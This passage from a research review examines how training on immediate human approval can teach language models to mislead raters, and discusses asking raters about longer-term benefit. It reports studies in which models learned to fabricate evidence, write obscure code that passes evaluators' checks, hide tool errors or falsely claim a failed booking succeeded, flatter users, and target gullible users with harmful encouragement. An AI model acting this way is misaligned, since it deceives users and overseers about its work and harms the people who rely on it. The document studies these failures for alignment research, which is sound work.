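| 0 | 50% | −0.10 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.15 | 45% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.19 | 36% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 99% | −0.20 | 28% | −0.06 |

With immediate ratings, stronger training raises the average score but lowers the customer's average utility, while the reward model's error stays the same size. As Shapira and colleagues put it, optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. The effect also depends on how often the assistant gave confident answers before training. If it had given them only 1% of the time, training at a strength of 1 would raise the share to just 2.7%.

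The reward model learns to score confident and cautious answers differently only from comparisons between the two, since raters choose between two confident answers on other qualities. The kind of answer that raters prefer more often does not always get the higher score. The reward model has to fit the strength of each preference as well as its direction, so a few strong preferences for cautious answers can outweigh many slight preferences for confident ones.

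Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of N responses made endorsement more common as N grew. It made endorsement less common on the other prompts, where corrections scored higher. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, neither of which a developer has.

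### Goodhart's law

Liang and colleagues describe the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 observation by Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Three of them help to explain why immediate ratings favour confident answers.

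In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the measure is just an imperfect guide to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. Any noisy rating has this problem.

The causal kind arises when the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Confidence could work the same way. People who know a subject often sound confident, so a rater has some reason to trust a confident tone, but a model can learn the tone without the knowledge.

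In the adversarial kind, the system being trained manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak for adversarial strategies. The television example is close to this kind because the answer changes the belief that the rater uses to score it. But it requires no strategy, since training only has to make the wording that scored well more frequent.

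### When raters see only part of the work

The customer can't see the future, and raters may also not see everything an assistant has already done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only a partial record of the assistant's actions, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the record that suggests the better result. Given enough comparisons, training selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater, even though it may not be the best behaviour.

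Lang and colleagues measure by how much a rater overestimates or underestimates the true value of the assistant's work. They then define two failures, each relative to an assistant that behaves as well as possible:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The trained assistant causes more overestimation than the ideal one and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification.** The trained assistant causes less underestimation than the ideal one, but the true value of its work is lower.

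They prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, an assistant that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with an ideal assistant that doesn't look best.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. The driver alone is worth 1 point and both together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the error appears in the log, the result is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that after a failure the log looks as if the assistant had installed the driver and never tried CUDA. Suppose the user values a hidden failure at −9.

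If the user thinks there is a 30% chance that such a log hides a failure, it looks worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. That is higher than the −4 for an honest report, so training favours hiding errors. Training favours honest reporting once the user's suspicion exceeds 50%; at 60%, for example, the same log looks worth −5.

Their other example shows that suspicion can cause trouble too. The assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log. A verbose setting would prove that it worked, but would also produce pages of output that the user doesn't want to read. Suppose the installation succeeds 80% of the time and the extra output makes the outcome one point worse for the user. If the user sees no mention of NumPy in the log and thinks the chance that it was installed is below 60%, the assistant learns to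 use the verbose setting, which is overjustification. If the user is more trusting, the assistant learns to skip NumPy altogether, because a log with no mention of NumPy already looks good enough to the user.

In simulations of both examples, the behaviour switched at or near the calculated thresholds. The simulations used tiny problems and an artificial rater, so they support the mathematics but can't show how often language models behave this way. Some evidence suggests that real raters face the same difficulty. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), an assistant could promise to read each file individually and then either do so or open all the files in one batch. Nine raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which it had done.

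Lang and colleagues leave out the case where the assistant tells the rater how things turned out, as when a program managing someone's savings tells her that they are growing. Liang and colleagues' argument covers such claims, because their rater's belief can depend on anything the assistant says. The two problems also call for different remedies, because letting a rater see everything the assistant did would reveal any hidden errors, but she still couldn't tell whether a leaking washing machine would last until November.

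Another possible remedy is to correct for what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples where ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices fitted more than one account of what the rater wanted. The correction also requires knowing the rater's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) concedes that nobody can model such beliefs precisely and looks for approximate models that would be good enough.

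### Errors that create no such incentive

The argument depends on errors that vary with some feature of the response. If the raters who knew the outcomes decided a quarter of their labels by coin toss, they would choose the confident answer about 47% of the time instead of 45%. The reward model's training signal would be weaker but would still favour caution.

Experiments with noisy labels are consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 80.4% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response. This was close to its score with clean labels. With entirely random labels, it scored 53.2%, little better than chance.

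Equal optimism about every response is harmless as well, since only differences between scores matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar distinction for raters who work under stress. Independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. If tired raters came to prefer soothing replies, the model would learn to give them, even though the replies had not caused the tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect.

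Even random error can do harm under strong optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), choosing the highest-scoring options does only slight damage. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extremes of real quality, the very top scores go mostly to options with large errors in their favour, and among these a higher score can even mean a worse result. A developer who picks the highest-rated of thousands of responses could then do badly even if none of them contained a misleading promise.

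There is no gap between foresight and hindsight when a user gets nearly all of a response's value while reading it, as with a limerick about his cat or a comforting reply after a funeral. The gap also closes when raters have accurate beliefs. A customer who knew that the chatbot's confident claims about resolution were right only 40% of the time would correctly value the confident answer at −0.2. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for a rater who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves, though they call the case unrealistic.

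Evaluators might also defend themselves by choosing carefully what to reward. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge trying to find out which of two AI systems is better informed. If she rewards each system according to how likely she thinks it is to be informed, the systems gain by giving answers she is already inclined to accept. She can counteract that incentive by choosing strategically which system to reward, but a contractor who picks whichever response she likes better isn't doing this.

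## What models learn when trained on immediate approval

The theory predicts that if raters favour confident answers, training will make a model more convincing but not necessarily more accurate. Researchers have tested this by training models on people's approval, or on a stand-in for it, and comparing the results with an independent standard, such as known correct answers. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, and in 2026 another team found serious faults in it.

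### More convincing but no more accurate

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

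The models were Llama 2 7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, both small even for 2024. The researchers trained them with PPO, using a different reward in each of three runs:

- **Task-specific reward model (reading).** It predicted how people had judged similar answers and arguments. Those people had no time limit.
- **General reward model (reading).** It learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
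- **Two simple tests (programming).** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written only 2.4 simple tests each on average.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

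| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater false positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

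The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted more wrong answers. On the reading task, the untrained model often undermined itself, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model argued consistently, quoted selectively and made up more plausible evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of its statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.

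The trained model's wrong programs had fewer obvious mistakes and more tangled logic. In one case, the program written by the model before training passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and evaluators spotted a missing condition because the code was clearly laid out. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its code was hard to follow, so an evaluator wrote three tests instead, and the program passed them all.

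#### Rewarding the right answer instead

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, or only programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead largely because the original rewards were inaccurate.

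The comparison is harder to interpret for reading than for programming. The accurate reward for reading did not depend on the argument, so training did nothing to make arguments persuasive, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This makes it hard to tell how a model would argue if its reward required both a correct answer and a good explanation.

### What changed when the model could read the story

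The reading experiment had a flaw besides imperfect raters. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the original code with the general reward model and got a similar result, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

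The code had cut each story to roughly 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Because the model being trained couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

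Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the stories again, the model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people short of time can't check long articles either. But their paper doesn't mention the restriction, and a person with three minutes can at least search a passage for a quotation. The experiment is better evidence about a reward model that can't check answers than about ordinary RLHF.

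Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their new result doesn't show whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Even if training does have that effect, users could still be better off. In their run, the model gave about 51 wrong answers per hundred before training and 28 afterwards. If evaluators had accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment, they would have approved about 24 wrong answers per hundred before training and 20 afterwards.

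Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three original set-ups. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. Nobody appears to have rerun that experiment without these limits, so its results are uncertain but not refuted.

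### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired raters, can teach a model to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and so needs no preference pairs. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations.

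In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it reported the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. It learned to encourage them, even though the original model was safety-trained and almost always responded well.

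At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage bad behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background details in the prompt, which implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The same targeting appeared when the details didn't mention gullibility. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting in its own training set-up and contrasts it with training where the model can't distinguish between types of user. In theory, such a model learns whatever works best on average across all users.

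A hired rater is harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. Assistants that keep a record of earlier conversations have more information about the user.

#### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

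The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

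Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Training often left scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and in the therapy setting where 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. A developer would have had to test the model on conversations like those of the susceptible users to see what it had learned.

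Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows how a model can respond to such users, but doesn't measure how common they are among real people.

### Claims that no longer follow what the model knows

A model that gives more false answers might no longer represent the facts correctly, or it might still represent them correctly but report them less faithfully. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities using models that had been rewarded in training for satisfying customers in the simulated shop from their RLHS work. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

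The researchers created three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, that entry was blank. The researchers then recorded how often a Llama 3 8B assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
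|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training but only 39% afterwards. After training, a customer who heard that a television had 8K resolution would have had much less reason to believe it.

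To estimate the model's own view, Liang and colleagues asked it about each feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, $y$ is 1 if it tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its probabilities, and one near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite of what its probabilities indicated would also score 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation.) The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The probabilities remained fairly informative, so the model seems to have kept much of its knowledge while its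 claims depended less on it.

Paltering did more harm to customers' decisions after RLHF. It means saying something true to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A paltering reply lowered the utility of the customer's decision by an estimated 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after, allowing for other kinds of misleading language. The loss from unsupported claims was about the same before and after (0.58 and 0.53).

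The evidence is weaker for paltering than for false claims. A language model labelled the replies, and people who labelled a sample agreed with one another only slightly (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The increase was also much smaller outside the shop, with each kind of misleading language rising by only about 8 to 10 points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. The shop was a severe test because an assistant could nearly always please the customer by saying that the cheapest product had everything she wanted.

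### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained a far larger model, GPT-4o, partly on feedback from real users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

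Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the launch tests specifically measured. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

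The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar information. A model that had learned to flatter users for thumbs up would also look better in a trial that counted thumbs up. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

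In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. In the later post, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good. Neither post explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests would probably have caught this update because its flattery was widespread, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that they could miss a model that flatters only a small group.

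OpenAI didn't publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the data caused. Another production team reached a similar conclusion about the risk. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the chat. These models' scores correlated well with those of the team's preference reward model, but an attempt to train on the predicted scores failed.

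One reason was that users often skipped the thumbs-up button when the assistant asked a clarifying question, then pressed it when they got a final answer. A model trained on these clicks would favour long answers over questions, and would tend to stop asking questions like response B's about the washing machine filling and draining. Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where replies like "have a good night" are common, so the reward favoured flattery. The team now uses these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

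### Poor checking or early ratings

Sceptics could attribute these failures to hurried raters or weak reward models, which asking for ratings later would not fix. That is largely right for Wen and colleagues' reading task. The correct answer was already in the passage when the evaluators judged the response, and later events would not have made it clearer. Giving the model and its reward model the full story improved accuracy without delaying the ratings.

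The 24-point rise in evaluators' false positive rate with the task-specific reward model doesn't rule out hurry as the cause, or show that unhurried ratings fail. That reward model learned from people who had no time limit, but it didn't have access to the story, so it could not have used the care those people had taken.

Better checking would also have caught many of the other failures. The booking tool's output showed the error, and GPT-4o-mini recognised much of the therapy chatbot's harmful advice by reading it.

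But ordinary users often can't get that information until they act. The traveller might discover at the airport that she has no ticket, and a rating she gave then would penalize the false confirmation. A later rating could help in such cases, even though a better-informed rater could have found the error earlier. The experiments described here show that training can amplify errors in approval. They don't show how much of the error comes from asking too soon, because none of them asked the same people, with the same information, to rate the same responses at different times.

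A short delay before rating can also make matters worse. In Williams and colleagues' last setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Some tried it during the conversation, and the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic, but a real smoker could also rate the advice after a first cigarette and years before any illness.

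## Asking raters to predict the longer-term effect

Collecting ratings after users have acted takes weeks, and many users never come back to give one. An easier fix is to keep collecting ratings immediately but ask raters which response will help the user more in the longer run, rather than which one they prefer. Raters still read the responses and choose between them, and the rest of the training stays the same.

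### What a different question can correct

A rater may think that the man who left his sister's birthday dinner early would benefit more from calling her, yet choose the reply that says she is overreacting because he would enjoy reading it more. If the developer asks which reply will have helped him more by Christmas, the rater may well choose the one that suggests calling her, because the question gives the rater a reason to use a judgement they had already made.

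But she still doesn't know that he left during his sister's speech, because he never mentioned it. She also can't know whether his sister will pick up the phone.

A simple formula separates the two parts of her choice:

$$S = wC + (1-w)\hat{H}$$

Here $S$ is the score the rater gives a reply, $C$ is how pleasant it is to read, $\hat{H}$ is how much she expects it to help, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on pleasantness. Asking her about the longer term should lower $w$, but it gives her no new facts to improve $\hat{H}$ with.

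Suppose the flattering reply has a pleasantness of 3 and a real benefit of −1, while the frank reply has a pleasantness of 0 and a real benefit of 1. A rater who predicts both benefits correctly, but gives pleasantness a weight of 0.5 and benefit the remaining 0.5, scores the flattering reply at 1 and the frank one at 0.5, so she picks the flattering reply. If the new question lowers the weight on pleasantness to 0.2, the scores become −0.2 and 0.8, and she picks the frank reply. Now suppose the man's one-sided story leads her to expect a benefit of 2 from the flattering reply. She then prefers it even if she ignores pleasantness.

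$\hat{H}$ is a foresight value, so a response can still raise it by promising too much.

Asking raters about results doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Balepur and colleagues' participants, who chose between plans, and the experts who scored research ideas on paper were all asked about results, and both groups predicted them badly.

### How far wording moves raters

Ordinary ratings seem to neglect some things that could matter later. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates features of responses to their ratings, controlling for the prompt, the model and the response's position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in relevance with a rating 3.69 points higher. Cautious wording had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points). These are correlations, and cautious wording is not always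 useful, but a question about consequences might make raters pay more attention to it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a change of wording is enough. They used clips of a vehicle crossing a grid, where each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. A viewer can judge a clip by the points collected in it, or by how much it changed the vehicle's prospects:

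$$\text{change in prospects} = R + V_{\text{end}} - V_{\text{start}}$$

$R$ is the points collected during the clip, and $V$ is the most the vehicle could expect to earn from a given position onwards. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so $V_{\text{start}}$ is 45. In one clip, it spends three moves fetching a coin and ends eight moves from the goal. It has collected −2 points, and the best total it can expect has changed by −2 + 42 − 45 = −5. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal. It has collected −3 points, and the best total it can expect has changed by −3 + 48 − 45 = 0. The first clip has the higher $R$, even though it leaves the vehicle with a lower expected total.

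When the researchers displayed the calculated values, or trained people to judge by a particular measure, people's choices followed that measure closely. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant for some measures and settings but not others. A developer can't display the true values for a reply about a family quarrel, because nobody knows them. What raters learn in training may not carry over to new tasks either. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training in a different setting didn't conform to the intended measure, perhaps because the work was too tiring.

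The wording of the question has also changed which advice ranks first. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked the same replies for overall effectiveness and for likely long-term benefit. Language models beat Reddit's best comments on both, but by a wider margin on long-term benefit. In the second study, Reddit comments polished by a model ranked first for overall quality, while polished GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. Nobody followed any of the advice, so it is unclear which ranking was more accurate.

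### Two rankings of the same advice

The same research group put the two questions side by side. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, were trying to train models that comfort some people and challenge others, instead of reassuring nearly everyone. They recruited Americans who said they had experience of giving advice and showed them people's accounts of real problems, each with several anonymous replies. The raters ranked the replies twice:

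- **Immediate preference.** Raters ranked the replies by which one the person asking "would most want to receive right now". The instructions added: "Focus on what would feel comforting, validating, acceptable, or emotionally relieving in the moment."
- **Longer-term help.** Raters put first "the response most likely to help in the longer run". They had to consider whether it would help the person make progress through clear understanding, informed decisions, responsibility, protection and realistic next steps, even if it was less comforting.

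In both rankings, raters are guessing about someone else. The immediate question also directs them towards comfort, unlike an ordinary preference question. Raters answering an ordinary question might already consider consequences, so the gap between these two rankings could be larger than the change a developer would see from replacing the ordinary question with the longer-term one.

In the first study, 178 raters compared six replies to each of four problems. The baseline was Olmo 3 7B, a small open assistant. Three other models were versions of it trained to imitate well-rated human replies from online communities. These versions disagreed with users more often, but much of the disagreement was merely harsh. For example, when a man wrote that he took fatty food away from his wife because of a medical condition, one of the models told him to work on his attitude.

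In the second study, 159 different raters compared four replies per problem. The new models learned from replies written by a model rather than from human wording. The researchers trained one on replies whose approach (comforting, challenging or practical) best matched a human reply to the same problem. They trained another with reinforcement learning, using quality scores from a judging model, and a third with both methods in that order.

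The table shows how often raters placed each model above the baseline, with 95% intervals for the second study.

| Model | Immediate preference | Longer-term help |
|---|---|---|
| Three imitation models (first study) | 23–25% | 25–26% |
| Matched approach only | 51.6% (47.5–55.8) | 52.7% (48.6–56.8) |
| Quality scores only | 51.4% (47.5–55.5) | 51.1% (47.5–54.7) |
| Matched approach, then quality scores | 49.5% (45.8–53.3) | 56.3% (52.4–60.1) |

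The imitation models lost heavily on both questions. The result was similar when the researchers included 21 people who had rushed. A statistical model of all 199 raters estimated the imitation models' win rates at 27–29% for immediate preference and 28–30% for longer-term help, with every 95% interval below 50%.

Raters thought people would want the two-stage model's replies about as often as the baseline's, but expected the two-stage model's to help more. The percentages for the two questions differed by 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). A developer who collected only immediate preferences would have concluded that the training had not improved the model.

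#### More expected help and more expected harm

The raters in the second study also scored each reply from 1 to 7 on whether following it could leave the person worse off. The two-stage model scored 0.21 points higher than the baseline on this measure of harm (0.08 to 0.34) and 0.15 points higher on honesty about risks and responsibilities (0.02 to 0.28).

The same raters therefore expected both more help and more harm from one model. Both could be true if frank advice benefits most people and badly hurts a few. The result could also reflect the two formats, since a ranking compares replies with one another while a harm score applies to each reply separately. In either case, a developer who trained on the longer-term ranking alone would have missed the raters' expectation of more harm. The judging models instead predicted that harm would fall.

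Kumar and colleagues treat this second study as exploratory. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the interval for longer-term help (50.9 to 61.5) still only just excluded 50%, and the interval for harm only just excluded zero. The gain in honesty was no longer clear. About a third of the raters also showed at least one possible sign of inattention, such as finishing in under ten minutes or leaving every ranking in the order the replies first appeared. Careless rankings would tend to pull both percentages towards 50%.

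The reward in the second stage was the average of a judging model's scores for tone, understanding, honesty, harm and unnecessary length. The researchers did not train any model on the longer-term ranking. The study therefore shows that raters' answers to the longer-term question can reveal a difference between finished models, but not what a model would learn if a developer trained it on those answers.

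### A question about reasoning for yourself

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask a model to settle personal questions for them. It calls a reply oracular if it hands the user an interpretation, a decision or a finished script, and non-oracular if it gives information or support that helps the user judge. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, "you should do it" is oracular, while facts about PhD programmes are not.

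The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write less oracular replies, then used direct preference optimisation to train four small open models to favour them. They recruited 200 participants and kept 198. Each participant saw ten prompts and, for each one, chose between a reply from the original model and one from its retrained version.

One group chose the reply they would prefer. The other group had to imagine that they wanted to think the problem through and reach their own view, and chose the reply that better suited that goal. The first group picked the retrained model's reply 46% of the time (p = 0.006 for the difference from 50%), and the second picked it 53% of the time (p = 0.048).

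These p-values are about what one would get by treating all 1,980 choices as independent. But each person made ten choices, and one person's choices tend to be similar, so the evidence for a majority in the second group is weaker than it looks. The evidence for the seven-point gap between the groups is more robust.

The study describes this as a comparison of short-term and long-term preferences, though the second question doesn't mention time. Participants had to judge which reply left more room for thought, which they could mostly tell from the text itself. They still chose the original model nearly half the time. Someone who wants to think for himself may still find a direct answer useful to argue with.

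### Why the question mattered more in some comparisons

Changing the question raised the imitation models' percentages by only one or two points, but raised those of the two-stage model and the non-oracular replies by about seven. The difference is partly because a percentage near 25% moves less than one near 50% for the same change in score. Converting the percentages to scores with the Bradley–Terry formula removes this effect, but most of the difference remains. The imitation models gain about 0.08 points, compared with 0.27 for the two-stage model and 0.28 for the non-oracular replies.

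A better explanation is that the question matters only when each reply is better in a different way. The imitation models were worse on everything. Raters scored them 1.9 to 2.0 points below the baseline for tone and about 1.5 points below it for honesty, so a rater who cared about either would reject them. The two-stage model matched the baseline on tone and did slightly better on honesty. Changing $w$ in the formula above can't reverse a choice when one reply is both more pleasant and apparently more helpful.

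The first study contains another hint of this. Two of the six replies came from the baseline model given different prompts. On immediate preference, those two and the model's ordinary reply each beat about 65% of competing replies. On longer-term help, the ordinary reply beat 67%, while the other two fell to 61% and 62%. Asking about longer-term help separated replies that raters had found about equally appealing, though it made little difference to the imitation models' results.

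In *LLMs as Oracles*, the researchers used only pairs in which a judging model had found the retrained reply less oracular, and their second question described almost exactly that difference, so the new wording had a good chance of working. A general request to think about the longer term might have less effect. When the researchers told models that a user wanted to figure a matter out alone, the replies became less oracular, but asking models to infer the user's long-term goals first hardly changed the replies. Those were instructions for writing replies, so human raters may react differently.

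Kumar and colleagues' raters each answered both questions, whereas each participant in *LLMs as Oracles* answered only one. Some of the raters who answered both may have repeated much of their first ranking in their second.

Wording can also shift ratings without making raters think about longer-term effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which two of 15 participants (about 13%) moved a score by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale when the wording changed but the meaning did not. The sample is small, but a difference between raters' answers to two questions still isn't enough to show that they have considered the consequences.

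### Checking the predictions against outcomes

All of these answers are judgements people made when they read the responses. Kumar and colleagues asked raters to predict what would help strangers, but didn't check whether it did. *LLMs as Oracles* had participants choose replies for someone who wants to reason independently, and didn't measure anyone's reasoning afterwards.

In a direct test, a model would write two replies to each person who needs advice, and raters would answer both the immediate and the longer-term question about the replies. Researchers would keep the cases where the raters' answers to the two questions favoured different replies, then randomly choose which reply each person received. Weeks or months later, they would compare how the two groups were doing. If the people who received the reply favoured on the longer-term question were doing better, that would show the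 question was useful.

The outcome measure would have to record what happened afterward, such as whether the man and his sister were speaking again, rather than another opinion of the reply. It would also need to record serious harm separately, because an average could hide it. Ideally, it would include the people affected by the advice.

Such a test would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 390 in each group for a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would have to recruit many more people than that, since the two questions often favour the same reply.

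Following people for that long is feasible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, in which participants talked to an AI every day about randomly assigned topics. The experiment was prompted by a concern that choices made right after a conversation might reflect only what was freshest in people's minds. It studied how people's preferences changed, not whether particular advice worked, but a trial of advice could follow people in a similar way.

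One successful trial would not show that raters' predictions are reliable enough for training. Raters might predict well for today's replies but badly for replies from a model that has learned to win their votes, for instance by adding a sensible-looking list of next steps to every reply. Kumar and colleagues found a mild version of this problem with their quality scores. When one judging model picked the best of 64 replies, the improvement measured by a second judging model was only 56% of that measured by the first. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the trial with a model trained on the longer-term question.

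## Learning from what the user says next

After reading response A, the woman with the leaking washing machine might write "thanks, I'll try that", mention that she fitted a new door seal last month, ask the same question in different words, or close the window. Her remark about the seal is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because it gives a reason and supplies a fact the hired rater lacked.

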